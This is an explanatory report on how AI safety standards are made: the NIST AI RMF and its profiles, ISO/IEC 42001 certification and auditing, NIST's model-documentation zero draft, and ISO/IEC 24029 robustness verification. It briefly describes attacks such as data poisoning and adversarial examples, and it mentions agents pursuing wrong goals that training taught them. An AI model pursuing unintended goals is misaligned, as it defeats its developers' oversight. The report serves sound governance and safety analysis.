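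NIST borrowed several of the framework's definitions from ISO. The definition of risk management comes from ISO 31000, a general standard on the subject, and the account of risk tolerance is adapted from an ISO vocabulary guide. NIST adapted its definition of an AI system from ISO/IEC 22989 and from a recommendation by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries. The shared vocabulary should make it easier for an ISO working group to reuse NIST's text.

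NIST's definition of an AI system doesn't exactly match the one in ISO/IEC 22989. The ISO/IEC definition refers to outputs generated for "human-defined objectives", while NIST's refers only to a given set of objectives. An AI agent that sets some of its own goals fits NIST's wording better. A committee that adopted a NIST passage would have to decide whether the difference mattered.

NIST contributes to SC 42's project 25568, on addressing risks in generative AI systems, which covers much the same subject as the profile. It also contributes to an amendment that adds generative AI to ISO/IEC 22989. NIST's staff can propose material from the profile in both projects, but the other experts in the working group don't have to accept it.

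Researchers outside NIST can also write profiles. The *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (2025) contains guidance for use with either the AI RMF or ISO/IEC 23894, which also covers AI risk management. Its list of issues for future versions includes agents that pursue the wrong goal because developers specified the goal badly or because training taught them a different one. Safety researchers have long studied these problems, but NIST's own profile has no separate category for them. An outside profile has less authority than NIST's, but it can address such problems before NIST decides that the evidence is sufficient.

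A legislature can also give the framework legal weight without a standards body. Colorado's original AI Act of 2024 recognised both the AI RMF, a NIST guideline, and ISO/IEC 42001, a consensus standard, as a basis for an affirmative defence. A company could cite its use of either one if the state accused it of breaking the law. The legislature repealed and replaced the Act in 2026, as *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* notes.

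### The ordered revision and newer documents

The framework outlasted a change of government, but there was pressure to alter it. In January 2025 President Trump revoked the executive order behind the generative AI profile, but NIST kept both the profile and the framework. That month, NIST's web page *AI Risk Management Framework* (2025) still mentioned the order and a separate State Department profile on AI and human rights. By June 2026 NIST had removed both mentions.

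In its AI Action Plan of 23 July 2025, the White House then told NIST to revise the AI RMF to remove references to misinformation, diversity, equity and inclusion, and climate change. The instruction names only the framework, but if NIST also applied it to the generative AI profile, it would probably have to rewrite the entries on information integrity, environmental impacts and harmful bias.

An administration can give such an order because NIST controls the text. In SC 42, the United States would have to persuade other countries to make the same cuts. Even so, NIST still described the revised version as in progress in August 2026, and no new text appears to have followed by early December, more than 16 months after the order. A revision that needs no ballot can still be slow if it is politically sensitive or a low priority.

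NIST's taxonomy of adversarial machine learning, which classifies attacks on AI systems and defences against them, shows how quickly the agency can work. NIST published one edition in January 2024 and another in March 2025, and released a draft of a third on 9 November 2026. The draft concentrates on attacks on AI agents and has a new index for them (NIST, 2026). It is open for comment until 18 December. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Hamin, 2026) explains that the common terminology is meant to inform other standards. The two editions and the draft came out within 34 months, less than the 36 that ISO now allows a single project to reach final approval. This comparison slightly overstates NIST's speed, because work on the first edition began before January 2024. But no national body had to vote on any of the versions, and NIST could add agents as soon as its own staff thought the research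 was ready. Committees that have based a standard on one edition have to keep up with the changes.

New profiles have been slower to appear. On 7 April 2026 NIST released a concept note for an AI RMF profile on critical infrastructure, such as power and water systems. NIST intends the profile to guide operators towards specific practices when they use AI. The concept note precedes a full draft, so operators do not yet have a list of actions like the one in the generative AI profile.

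The Cyber AI Profile is further along, but it is a profile of NIST's Cybersecurity Framework, though it also draws on the AI RMF, as the National Law Review notes. NIST took comments on a preliminary draft until 30 January 2026 and held a workshop on it that month. In *NIST Releases Draft Framework for AI Cybersecurity, Solicits Public Comment*, the law firm Crowell & Moring advises companies that regulators, federal agencies and plaintiffs could come to treat the profile as a de facto benchmark for whether a company took enough care over security. A company might then be faulted for ignoring a voluntary guideline that no standards body approved.

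## ISO/IEC 42001: a management standard for AI

ISO/IEC 42001 is the best-known standard from SC 42, the ISO and IEC subcommittee for AI. It contains requirements for how an organisation manages its AI work, including policies, roles, risk assessments and audits. An organisation that meets them can get a certificate from an outside auditor. The standard has no requirements for how a model behaves, so a certificate is evidence about an organisation's management and only indirectly about its models.

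### What a management system standard is

A management system is the policies, objectives and processes an organisation uses to direct some part of its work. ISO 9001 covers management systems for quality, and ISO/IEC 27001 covers them for information security. Under ISO 9001, a factory chooses many of its own quality targets. To be certified, it has to show an auditor that it sets these targets, checks whether it meets them and corrects its mistakes.

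These are process requirements. A performance requirement states a result, like the benefits agency's limit of no successful leaks in 1,000 attempts. The matching process requirement would be for the company to decide what leak rate it can accept, test for leaks and keep the results.

SC 42 chose a management standard so that outside firms could audit and certify companies, according to *SC 42 Business Plan 2021* (2021). The choice also made adoption easier because ISO's management standards share clause numbers, headings and much of their wording. A company that already follows ISO/IEC 27001 can therefore extend its existing audits and paperwork to AI.

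### From proposal to publication

Work began in October 2019, when SC 42 set up an advisory group under Jim MacFie of Canada. A new management standard needs a justification study to show that it is viable, and the group had until April 2020 to prepare one, according to the *SC 42 Business Plan 2020* (2020).

SC 42 finished approving the project on 26 August 2020. It gave the work to its foundational working group, with Marta Janczarski, also from Canada, as editor. The text had reached the committee draft stage by September 2021. The enquiry draft was open for public comment at the end of 2022, and British readers had until 2 January 2023 to respond, according to a forum post on the AI Standards Hub, a British website. The final ballot ran from 6 October to 1 December 2023, according to the cover of the final draft, ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Management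 system* (2023). ISO and IEC published the standard on 18 December.

The project took just under 40 months from approval, or more than four years counting the advisory group's work. The catalogue entry in iTeh Standards' *Information technology* (2023) gives a due date of 26 August 2023, exactly 36 months after approval. The final ballot opened more than a month later. Under the stricter rules ISO introduced in October 2026, SC 42 might have needed an extension to avoid cancellation.

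The vote counts do not appear to be public for any stage. The final ballot must have met the usual thresholds, but outsiders cannot tell how many countries objected or why. Such gaps are common, and Roberts and Ziosi interviewed 50 experts on AI standards for *Can we standardise the frontier of AI?* partly because so little information about the drafting process is public.

### The clauses and the annex of controls

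India adopted the standard without changes in 2024. The Indian edition, the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Information Technology — Artificial Intelligence — Management System* (2024), contains the full text, with the requirements in clauses 4 to 10.

Clause 4 requires the organisation to identify its role, such as developing, selling or only using AI, and to decide which activities the management system covers. Clause 5 makes top management responsible for an AI policy and for assigning roles. Clause 7 covers resources, staff competence and record-keeping. Clause 8 requires the organisation to carry out its plans and to repeat its risk assessments at planned intervals or when something significant changes. Clause 9 covers monitoring, internal audits and reviews by top management, and clause 10 the correction of failures.

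Clause 6, on planning, matters most for safety. The organisation must set criteria for which risks are acceptable, then assess each risk's likelihood, where applicable, and its consequences for the organisation, individuals and society. A separate impact assessment must consider foreseeable misuse as well as intended use. The organisation then chooses controls, which are measures that reduce or otherwise change a risk, and a designated manager must approve the plan and accept any remaining risk.

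Annex A lists 38 controls in nine areas.

| Area | Controls | Example of what the organisation does |
|---|---|---|
| Policies | 3 | Writes a policy for developing or using AI |
| Internal organisation | 2 | Sets up a process for reporting concerns |
| Resources | 5 | Documents data, tools, computing resources and staff skills |
| Impact assessment | 4 | Assesses possible effects on individuals and society |
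| System life cycle | 9 | Defines tests and the criteria for using them |
| Data | 5 | Records where its data came from |
| Information for others | 4 | Plans how to tell users about incidents |
| Use of AI | 3 | Keeps to a system's intended uses |
| Suppliers and customers | 3 | Divides responsibilities between the parties |

An organisation does not have to adopt all 38 controls. It must compare its own controls with the list to check that it has not missed any it needs, and write a "statement of applicability" that justifies including or excluding each control. It can exclude a control if its risk assessment found the control unnecessary.

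Annex B gives more detailed guidance on each control, but an organisation that ignores any of it does not have to give a reason in the statement. For example, the control on reporting concerns requires only that a process exists. The guidance covers anonymity or confidentiality for staff and protection from reprisals, which safety researchers at a frontier laboratory would probably care about more than whether a process exists.

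### What came from research and what from older standards

The bibliography lists no research papers. Of its 29 entries, 27 are ISO or IEC documents, and the other two are a specification for describing datasets and NIST's AI RMF.

Much of the text comes from older management standards. The clause structure is the one that ISO management standards share, and the definition of a control comes from ISO 31000. The annex of reference controls and the statement of applicability follow the pattern of ISO/IEC 27001. Most of the AI-specific material is in the annexes and in clause 6, which includes the impact assessment.

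Research contributed indirectly. The guidance names three attacks that security researchers had already studied: data poisoning (corrupting the training data), model stealing (copying a model, often by querying it many times), and model inversion (reconstructing training data from a model's outputs). It lists them as threats to consider but gives no method for testing a model against them. It also covers drift, a change in performance that can occur when the data a system processes in use no longer resemble its training data.

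For technical detail, the guidance refers readers to other SC 42 documents, including a technical report on neural network robustness and a technical specification on measuring classification performance. A finding in one of these lighter documents can therefore appear in a certifiable standard, though usually as background reading.

The AI RMF appears in a note about the roles organisations can have. According to the bibliography, the drafters viewed it on 17 April 2023, after the British comment period had closed. They could evidently still add or update a minor reference at that point, but a new requirement for testing models would have been much harder to add.

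### Example: auditing a dangerous capability

Suppose a frontier developer has a new model that might be able to break into company networks without human help. The developer's policy is to withhold any model that succeeds in more than one in ten attempts against a simulated network. The model fails in all ten test attempts, and the developer releases it.

An auditor could ask the developer to show:

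- that its management system covers the development of this model, and not only the products it sells to businesses;
- its written risk criteria, including the one-in-ten limit, which might come from the developer's own frontier safety framework;
- a risk assessment that considers harm to people outside the company, and an impact assessment that considers misuse by criminals;
- the test plan, the results and evidence that the testers were competent;
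- the deployment plan, and the approval of the manager who accepted the remaining risk;
- its arrangements for monitoring the model after release, telling users about incidents and repeating the assessment after a significant change.

If the records were complete and the staff described the same process in interviews, the auditor would probably find that the developer conformed to the standard.

The auditor could not conclude that the model was unable to break into networks. Ten attempts are too few, because a model that succeeds a quarter of the time would still fail all ten in about one test out of 18. The testers might also have written poor prompts or given the model too few tools. A good auditor could challenge the test, since the standard requires a risk assessment process designed to give valid and consistent results. But the standard specifies no sample size or test method, so the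 developer could reasonably disagree.

The auditor also could not conclude that one in ten was a safe limit. Another developer could set its limit at one in two, follow the same steps and obtain the same certificate.

### Certification and ISO/IEC 42006

ISO writes standards but does not certify anyone. Private certification bodies audit companies, and accreditation bodies check the certification bodies. An audit has two stages. In the first, the auditor reviews the company's documents, judges how well the company understands the requirements and reports any gaps, as the audit firm Sensiba explains in *What Is ISO/IEC 42001?* In the second, the auditor checks whether people follow the system in practice. A certificate normally lasts three years, with a shorter audit at least once a year, and a frontier developer may release several models between audits.

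ISO/IEC 17021-1 contains the general requirements for bodies that certify management systems. ISO/IEC 42006 adds requirements for bodies that certify against ISO/IEC 42001, so that they can show they are competent and consistent, according to iTeh Standards' *ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42*. One purpose, according to Genorma's *ISO/IEC DIS 42006*, is to make certificates from different auditors comparable.

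The draft of ISO/IEC 42006, which sets rules for auditing against ISO/IEC 42001, was approved for its final ballot on 17 October 2024, ten months after ISO/IEC 42001 came out. Until ISO and IEC published those rules, certification bodies had no final AI-specific requirements to follow, so the earliest certificates may be less comparable than later ones.

Two other companion standards give guidance, ISO/IEC 42005 on impact assessments and ISO/IEC 23894 on risk management. In April 2024 ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42 (2024) also registered preliminary work on guidelines for auditing AI management systems and approved a proposal for a handbook for small and medium-sized companies. Certification firms have a commercial interest in these standards and some access to the drafting. ISO lists the TIC Council, a trade association for testing, inspection and certification companies, among the organisations that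 can take part in SC 42's working groups.

The frontier developer Anthropic announced its certification in 2025. Roberts and Ziosi cite Anthropic and Infosys, an Indian technology services company, as examples of organisations that have begun to use the standard. They describe such uptake as an exception, since their interviewees reported low adoption of international AI standards in general. One reason was that industry consortia and government institutes publish documents that cover similar topics.

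No reliable public total of certificates exists. Roberts and Ziosi found no public dataset of which organisations adopt which standards. A total would also be hard to interpret, because each organisation sets the scope of its own management system. One certificate might cover a developer's whole business and another a single product.

National adoption is easier to trace. The standard now has a European edition as well as an Indian one, and Slovenia published the European edition as a national standard in May 2026, according to iTeh Standards' *Information technology* (2026). Adoption as a European standard does not by itself mean that a company using it is legally presumed to comply with the EU's AI Act.

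### Process requirements against performance requirements

The main criticism of ISO/IEC 42001 is that a certified company can release an unsafe model without breaching the standard. The company has to assess the risk, apply the controls it considers necessary and have the appropriate manager accept the remaining risk. But the assessment can be wrong, and according to a note in the standard, controls may not always have the intended effect. Customers may still read the certificate as a judgement on the product. Sensiba advertises "improved credibility with customers, regulators, investors" as a benefit of certification, but this could be more credibility than the audit justifies.

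The usual reply is that process requirements stay valid when the technology changes. The history of ISO/IEC 42001 supports this. The text reached the committee draft stage more than a year before OpenAI released ChatGPT. None of its 38 controls mentions generative AI, but a developer can still apply all of them to a language model or an AI agent.

Performance requirements from the same period would probably have become outdated. The guidance gives the example of a company that judges its system by the F1 score and sets its own target. The F1 score combines two measures of a classifier: the share of the items it flags that are correct, and the share of the items it should flag that it finds. The score suits a system that detects fraudulent payments, but is little use for judging whether a model could help someone attack a power grid. If SC 42 had made a particular score compulsory, it would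 have had to revise the standard for newer models, whereas the requirement to choose a suitable measure still applies.

Roberts and Ziosi favour a similar division of work, in which formal standards bodies deal with well-established, "trailing-edge" problems and partner with faster institutions that write detailed technical specifications. Their case study was fairness in language models, and they caution that it may not represent other areas of AI governance. The argument seems at least as strong for dangerous capabilities, where test methods change quickly.

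ISO/IEC 42001 has lasted partly because it leaves the hardest decisions to the company. For a dangerous capability, the company decides how to test for it and how much of it is too much. A developer under commercial pressure has reasons to be lenient on both, and an auditor with no outside benchmark can do little about it.

A law or contract could supply the missing limit. Clause 5 requires an AI policy that includes a commitment to meet applicable requirements, which can come from regulators or customers. If a regulator set a maximum success rate for simulated attacks and specified the test, an auditor could check whether the developer had built both into its process.

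## Model and dataset documentation: NIST's first zero draft

A zero draft is a draft standard that NIST prepares with public comment and then offers to a standards body as a starting text. NIST's first zero draft covers the documentation that developers publish about AI models and datasets. Researchers had proposed formats for this documentation in 2018, and NIST released its full draft in July 2026. The draft's bibliography is still empty, so it doesn't show which papers NIST relied on, but many of the draft's fields closely match the ones researchers proposed.

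### Datasheets and model cards

In the electronics industry, every component comes with a datasheet that lists its operating characteristics and test results. *Datasheets for Datasets* (Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues, 2018) proposed datasheets for the data that developers use to train and test AI. It groups its questions into seven categories: motivation, composition, collection, preprocessing and labelling, uses, distribution, and maintenance. Under collection, for example, a dataset's creators explain how they obtained the data, whether the people in it consented, and how much they paid any crowdworkers.

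A datasheet helps other people decide whether a dataset suits their task. Gebru and colleagues also wanted dataset creators to reflect on their own choices, so they worded the questions to discourage yes-or-no answers and opposed automating the process.

*Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018) proposed a one- or two-page record for each trained model. A model card has nine sections: model details, intended use, factors that could affect performance, metrics, evaluation data, training data, results, ethical considerations, and caveats. Its most distinctive feature is a breakdown of results by group, and by combinations of groups such as age and sex. Before model cards, people mainly compared models by their performance on a whole test dataset, according to *Aspirations and Practice of Model Documentation* (2022).

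Mitchell and colleagues wrote a sample card for a model that detects smiles in photographs. When the model labelled someone as smiling, it was wrong much more often for older men than for other groups. It was also more likely to miss a real smile in men than in women. A single accuracy score would not have shown either problem.

*From Machine Learning Documentation to Requirements* (2025) reports that each of the two papers has more than 2,000 citations and that Hugging Face, a platform for sharing open models, has adopted model cards. This suggests that developers know about the formats, but they may not fill them in completely. When Gebru and colleagues tested their questions with product teams at two large US technology companies, teams tended to avoid the legal and ethical questions if these had their own section, so the researchers spread them across the other sections. Google's data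 cards, a lighter version of the datasheet, record less information.

The questions in datasheets also do not specifically cover the security of a dataset, as *Expanding ML-Documentation Standards For Better Security* (2025) points out.

A model card's accuracy depends on the people who write it, and Mitchell and colleagues thought it unlikely, at least in the near term, that anyone could standardise the cards enough to prevent misleading results. They recommended using them alongside outside audits and adversarial testing.

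### How the Zero Drafts process works

NIST launched the Zero Drafts project in March 2025 in response to two problems that people in the field kept raising. AI standards were urgent, and they needed a wider range of expertise than standards committees usually have. The process has five steps:

1. NIST proposes topics and collects views on which to choose and what to include.
2. It publishes an outline for each chosen topic. The outline on documentation was open for comment from 12 September to 17 October 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert.
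3. It publishes a full draft. The documentation draft came out at the end of July 2026, with comments due by 16 September.
4. It revises the draft, with further rounds of comment if necessary.
5. It submits the result to a standards body as a proposal for a new project.

NIST described the next revision as "possibly final". As of early December 2026, it appears to have neither published a final version nor submitted one. ANSI's *NIST Seeks Public Comments on Initial "Zero Draft" for AI Documentation* (2026) notes that late comments may still be useful, because NIST can draw on them when it takes part in the later committee work.

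NIST plans to send the text to INCITS/AI, the American committee that mirrors SC 42. INCITS/AI would then have to propose it to SC 42 as a new project, and SC 42 would have to accept it. Under the normal rules, the experts in the working group could then rewrite any part of the text. NIST wrote in its *Extended Outline* (2025) that it expected to have no more influence over the standard than a typical contributor. By July 2026 it expected to "contribute heavily", but still as one of many participants.

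### Four topics, two choices

NIST originally offered four topics, which ANSI's *NIST Launches Pilot Project to Propel AI Innovation, Accelerate Standards Development* (2025) lists:

- documentation of AI systems and data;
- methods and metrics for testing AI;
- maps of the concepts and terms that describe AI systems and the organisations involved;
- technical measures against the risks of synthetic content, such as watermarks.

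NIST chose documentation and testing based on public input, and adjusted the scope of both topics to limit overlap with existing standards projects. The testing draft, still an outline in July 2026, is a general framework rather than a set of test methods. NIST may return to the other two topics if it extends the pilot.

Both topics are in the group that NIST ranks as urgent and ready for a standard. Terminology is in the same group, but NIST set it aside, so readiness can't have been the only consideration. SC 42 already has a vocabulary standard, which may have made new work on terms less pressing.

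Interpretability and explainability rank lowest, along with the design of human-AI interaction for decision-making. The documentation draft still has an optional field where developers can describe their efforts to make a model's outputs understandable, but it provides no method for checking whether those efforts worked.

### Scope and required fields

The draft is *Guidance and Templates for Public-Facing AI Documentation* (2026), by Amironesei and Dunietz of NIST. It applies to documentation that an organisation intends to publish, even if the model or dataset itself stays private. It covers every type of AI model, from simple predictive models to large language models. The first half of the main text describes what documentation can affect, such as trust and the speed of releases, and then advises on what makes a good document and how to organise the work. The rest is mainly templates.

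NIST wrote the draft in ISO's language, in which "shall" marks a requirement and "should" a recommendation. Each template has a few main fields. Anyone can write a profile, which is a document that adapts a template to a particular use, and NIST wrote a default profile for each template, with subfields and stricter rules. These profiles are unrelated to the AI RMF.

| Main field | Dataset template | Default dataset profile | Model template | Default model profile |
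|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying descriptors | Required | Required | Required | Required |
| Intended use | Optional | Sometimes recommended | Optional | Recommended |
| Usage rights and restrictions | Optional | Sometimes required | Optional | Sometimes required |
| Composition and provenance | Recommended | Required | Not included | Not included |
| Design | Not included | Not included | Optional | Recommended |
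| Training | Not included | Not included | Optional | Recommended |
| Evaluation | Optional | Sometimes required | Optional | Recommended |
| Maintenance and monitoring | Optional | Sometimes recommended | Optional | Recommended |
| Governance | Recommended | Recommended | Recommended | Recommended |

A developer could correctly claim to conform to the basic templates by publishing a page that identifies its model, without describing how it was trained or tested. The default model profile also requires a short description, a version number for the documentation and, in most commercial cases, the licence terms, but no test results.

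The default profiles are stricter about datasets than about models. If a dataset has a defined task, its provider must document how it checked that the data suit that task. If someone has publicly traced harm to the dataset or a similar one, the provider must also include an analysis of risks and impacts. For a model in the same situation, NIST only recommends such an analysis. It gives no reason for the difference, which is hard to justify on safety grounds.

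NIST's 2025 outline was more ambitious and recommended that developers complete every field. In the draft, NIST explains that the basic templates have to suit all contexts and that profiles can be stricter. This is a reasonable way to get a text through a committee, but the standard's safety value would then depend largely on which profiles people write and who insists on them.

The draft does require a developer that publishes information belonging in one of the fields to put the information, or a reference to it, in that field. Someone comparing ten models would know where to look for the evaluation results and could see which developers had left them out.

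### What a stricter profile could do

The frontier developer in the ISO/IEC 42001 example released a model after it failed all ten attempts to break into a simulated network. Under NIST's default model profile, the developer could leave this test out of its public documentation. If it reported the result, it could also include a confidence interval in an optional field for the reliability of evaluations. With zero successes in ten attempts, the true success rate could be as high as about 26% at 95% confidence, so a reader could see that the test was too small to support the developer's limit of one in ten.

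A profile for models with advanced cyber capabilities could make that field compulsory. It could also require the number of attempts, the tools the model had, and the level of access given to outside testers. NIST's rules let a profile add fields and make optional ones required, but not weaken the basic template. A certification scheme can also treat a profile's recommendations as requirements.

A profile would have to leave out some details. NIST warns that evaluation results can help attackers as well as customers, and recommends omitting information unsuitable for publication. Developers could stretch this advice to withhold more than they need to about dangerous capabilities. A good profile would specify what they must still disclose, such as the size of the test and the overall result.

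### What survived from the research

Many of the questions from 2018 are still in the default profiles in some form, but several of those about people have disappeared.

| Subject in the 2018 papers | July 2026 default profiles |
|---|---|
| Intended and unsuitable uses | Fields for both, though unsuitable uses are optional |
| Reason for creating the dataset | No separate field |
| Funding | Optional |
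| Data workers | Recommended field on annotators' role and methods, but not their pay |
| Consent | Recommended if the collection method calls for it, with no field on withdrawing consent |
| Personal data | Required if the provider knows the dataset contains it |
| Subpopulations in the dataset | No field |
| Energy and money spent on collecting data | No field |
| Model results by group | Optional field that covers "disaggregated" results but names no groups |
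| Ethical considerations | No field, but a conditional one for risks and impacts |

NIST treats personal data more firmly than the original proposal did, since Gebru and colleagues could not require anything. The draft also covers funding, as theirs did. But the breakdown of results by group, the central idea of model cards, is now a single word in an optional field. A developer could fill in that field with results by programming language without checking how the model performs for different groups of people.

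The first question in the original datasheet was why the dataset was created. NIST's 2025 outline included the reason in its field on intended use, but the July 2026 draft leaves it out. Developers may add their own fields, so they can still include anything NIST dropped, but they don't have to.

The additions reflect how AI development has changed since 2018. The draft adds fields for synthetic data, the earlier models a new model derives from, and training that teaches a language model to refuse harmful requests. Developers can also report incidents and explain how they will retire a model. They can partly fill the gap in security by adding a cryptographic signature, which lets users check that nobody has altered the files. Between the outline and the draft, NIST also added a field for evaluation by outsiders, including whether they could examine the model's internal workings or only send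 it queries.

The purpose has shifted too. Gebru and colleagues wanted people to write datasheets by hand because the writing made them think. NIST also expects documentation to improve a company's internal decisions, but it puts more emphasis on making documents easy to search and compare. It recommends a machine-readable version and considers partial automation a benefit. This suits a customer comparing hundreds of models, but a form filled in by software may not prompt anyone to reconsider a bad dataset.

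Mitchell and colleagues' worry that model cards could mislead still applies. An auditor can check that a required field is present and contains the right kind of information. But NIST only recommends that the information be factual and based on evidence, and that someone review the document for accuracy. Evaluation by outsiders would be a better check, but it is optional.

### The dispute over whole systems

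NIST defines a model narrowly, as its architecture and parameters (the numbers set during training). The draft therefore excludes the software around the model, including classifiers that block dangerous outputs. NIST had received considerable interest in documenting whole systems, but judged that there was too little research and practice to base a standard on.

The Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), a US digital rights group, objected in its comments on the outline. It argued that many of AI's most significant risks come from how components interact, and it had found several research frameworks for documenting systems, according to CADE's *The Center for Democracy & Technology calls for stronger system-level guidance*. It asked NIST at least to acknowledge the importance of system documentation and commit to future work on it.

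NIST kept the exclusion and left systems to future work. It also asked reviewers how it could include components such as output classifiers without covering entire systems, since it had found no principled cutoff.

CDT's objection is particularly strong for frontier AI. If a chatbot refuses to help with a weapon only because a separate classifier blocks the answer, documentation of the model alone will make the product look more dangerous than it is. If a developer connects a fairly harmless model to tools that let it run code or send money, the same documentation can make the product look safer than it is. NIST may still be right that no single format is ready, since there are several competing research frameworks and no agreed practice. But as a result, the draft standard covers what researchers had worked out by 2018 better than what matters most for current products.

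### Speed and participation

The pilot took nearly 17 months from launch to a full public draft. The two comment periods lasted only about five and seven weeks. After comments on the outline closed, NIST took about nine months to process them and write and publish the draft. This was the longest identifiable gap, so a small team at one agency can evidently be a bottleneck too.

A draft submitted by NIST still has to go through every SC 42 ballot. It can save time only in drafting, and only if the working group accepts most of NIST's text. The group could lose much of that advantage if it reopens the question of whole systems. Dunietz's *AI Standards Zero Drafts*, a slide presentation by the project's leader, describes faster and broader standards development as something the pilot still has to demonstrate.

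NIST has made it easier to comment. Anyone can email comments without joining a committee, and outside groups can hold listening sessions. NIST also collects views through the federal working group on AI standards and through its AI consortium, which has brought together more than 280 organisations.

Some of the public comments on the outline came from well-established groups. BSA (2025), which represents software companies, wanted different tiers of documentation, more protection for proprietary information, and a better fit with existing transparency efforts. Richards (2025), writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, praised the process as inclusive. BSA, the Chamber and CDT all employ people to respond to government consultations. Their comments show that both industry and civil society took part, but not that the pilot reached researchers or small companies who would otherwise have stayed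 out of standards work.

It is also hard to tell whose comments influenced the draft. NIST says industry in particular wanted standardised documentation, and the flexible templates suit companies that want to disclose less, but the draft does not link its changes to particular comments. Submissions are public, so an outside researcher could compare them with the final text.

Commenters have no vote once the text reaches INCITS/AI and SC 42. If NIST adds a field because a safety researcher suggested it, the researcher will need a seat on a committee, or an ally there, to defend it.

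## Test methods: neural network robustness and red-teaming

NIST's documentation draft has fields for evaluation results but doesn't explain how to run an evaluation. SC 42 is trying to fill that gap and has drawn on two lines of safety research. Robustness researchers study whether a small change to an input can change a neural network's answer, and can sometimes prove that it can't. Red-teamers attack a system to find failures. Robustness research has led to an International Standard, while the red-teaming documents are still drafts.

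### Small changes that fool a network

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, made image classifiers fail by altering pictures too slightly for people to notice. They searched for the smallest change that would produce a wrong label. One such change made a network classify a school bus as an ostrich. Other networks, including some trained on different data, often misclassified the same altered pictures.

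Ordinary testing can find altered inputs that cause a neural network to make errors, but it can't rule them out. A tester who tries a million altered pictures without finding an error has still left nearly all the possible ones untried. Formal methods, which are mathematical techniques for proving that a system meets a specification, can cover all of them at once. They are usually used to prove local robustness, which means that for one particular input, no change within a stated bound alters the network's answer.

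A simple classifier shows how such a proof works. It multiplies its two inputs by weights of 2 and −1, adds the results to get a score, and answers "yes" if the score is above zero. For the input (1, 0.5), the score is 2 × 1 − 1 × 0.5 = 1.5, so the answer is yes.

Suppose an attacker can move each input by at most *e*. To lower the score as much as possible, the attacker reduces the first input by *e*, which subtracts 2*e* from the score, and raises the second by *e*, which subtracts another *e*. The score therefore can't fall below 1.5 − 3*e*. This is above zero whenever *e* is less than 0.5, so no change of that size can alter the answer. At *e* = 0.5 the attacker can reach (0.5, 1), where the score is zero.

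The guarantee holds only around (1, 0.5). The input (0.3, 0.5) also gets a yes, but its score is just 0.1, and an attacker can bring that down to zero by moving each of its two values by about 0.033.

Real networks are harder because they are not linear. Many consist of units that are either on or off for a given input. Once we know which units are on, the calculation is as simple as the one above, but *n* units can have up to 2ⁿ combinations. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) introduced a solver that avoids checking most of them. It was used to prove properties of networks for a prototype aircraft collision avoidance system, each with 300 such units and so about 10⁹⁰ possible combinations. The paper also showed that the general problem is NP-complete, so a method that is fast in every case is very unlikely to exist.

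Abstract interpretation needs less computation. It tracks a range of possible values through the network instead of exact ones, and it can lose information on the way. For example, two units might always output the same number as each other, somewhere between 0 and 1, and the final score might be the first minus the second plus 0.5. The score is then always 0.5. A calculation that treats the units separately gives a range from −0.5 to 1.5, so it can't confirm that the score stays positive, even though the network is safe.

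### What the ISO/IEC 24029 series took from this work

SC 42 published the first part of its series on robustness in March 2021. ISO/IEC's *Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2021) is a technical report that gives background on existing methods.

The second part, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks*, is a full International Standard on formal methods. It came out in August 2023, nearly ten years after Szegedy and colleagues' paper. Under the standard, the developer models the network mathematically, states the requirement in mathematical terms, and applies a method such as a solver or abstract interpretation. The result is a proof, a counterexample or inconclusive.

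The standard uses the term "local robustness" almost exactly as researchers do. In one example, a network has correctly labelled a picture as a car, and the developer wants to prove that it will give the same label to every version of the picture rotated by up to five degrees. The standard also covers global robustness, a guarantee that holds for all possible inputs. Such a guarantee is easier to specify where each input has a clear meaning, and SC 42's example is a system that prevents collisions between aircraft, the same kind that Katz and colleagues studied.

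Some of the text is binding. A developer who uses a stability criterion (a rule for deciding whether the output stays the same) must define the sets of inputs and outputs and the property it expects. Developers who compare two networks must use the same task, inputs and objective for both. But SC 42 did not specify how large a change a network must withstand. One developer can prove that its classifier tolerates a rotation of five degrees, another can prove it for only one degree, and both can follow the standard.

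The text changed after the enquiry ballot, which ran from 12 July to 4 October 2022. The conditions for comparing networks were advice in that year's draft, ISO/IEC (2022), and became requirements in the published standard. The definitions got worse in two places. The draft defined "model", in the model-checking sense, as the "formal expression of a theory". The published standard gives that definition to "model checking", which is a way of verifying a system. A new note also describes a more sensitive network as less likely to react to informative changes, although the definition just above it implies the opposite.

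The third part covers statistical methods, which estimate from a sample how often a network fails. Such an estimate is weaker evidence than a proof, but a tester can obtain one for systems too large for a solver. The project began on 22 August 2023, according to *Artificial intelligence (AI)*, a project page from DIN, Germany's national standards body. ISO/IEC's public draft is dated 8 December 2025, and the enquiry vote had closed by June 2026.

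### Why the proofs do not reach language models

SC 42 acknowledged in the 2023 standard that formal methods can be difficult to scale, but described them as applicable to all types of neural network. The standard's vocabulary includes transformers, the design behind today's language models. NIST's *Outline* (2025), its plan for a standard on testing AI, states more bluntly that formal verification of large models is "not generally achievable".

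The two positions are compatible if "applicable" only means that the problem can be stated mathematically. NIST's description is more useful to a developer who needs an answer. The aircraft networks had a few hundred units each, while frontier models have billions of parameters. Range-based methods run faster than exact solvers, but the ranges tend to widen with each layer, so results for deep networks are often inconclusive.

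Besides computing power, testing local robustness requires a definition of a small change that should not affect the answer. For a photograph, this can be a slight change in brightness. Text is harder, because removing "not" from a sentence is a tiny edit that should change the answer, while a complete rewording may keep the meaning. In *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions*, Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019) avoided this problem by allowing only swaps between words with similar meanings. They could then train small text classifiers whose answers, on many test examples, provably stayed the same under every permitted combination of swaps. The guarantee covers only those swaps, whereas an attacker writing to a chatbot can use any words.

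The output is also a problem, because a chatbot has many acceptable answers to most questions. According to the standard, a stability criterion relies on knowing the expected answer in advance and suits cases where that answer should stay similar. A developer could try to prove something narrower, such as that the model never gives instructions for making a weapon, but would first have to define mathematically what counts as such instructions, and a faster solver would not help with that.

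Formal methods may still be useful for parts of a product built on a language model. A developer might verify a small classifier that takes numerical data, or the conventional software that limits which files an AI agent can open. Neither proof would show that the language model itself was safe.

### How red-teaming became a research method

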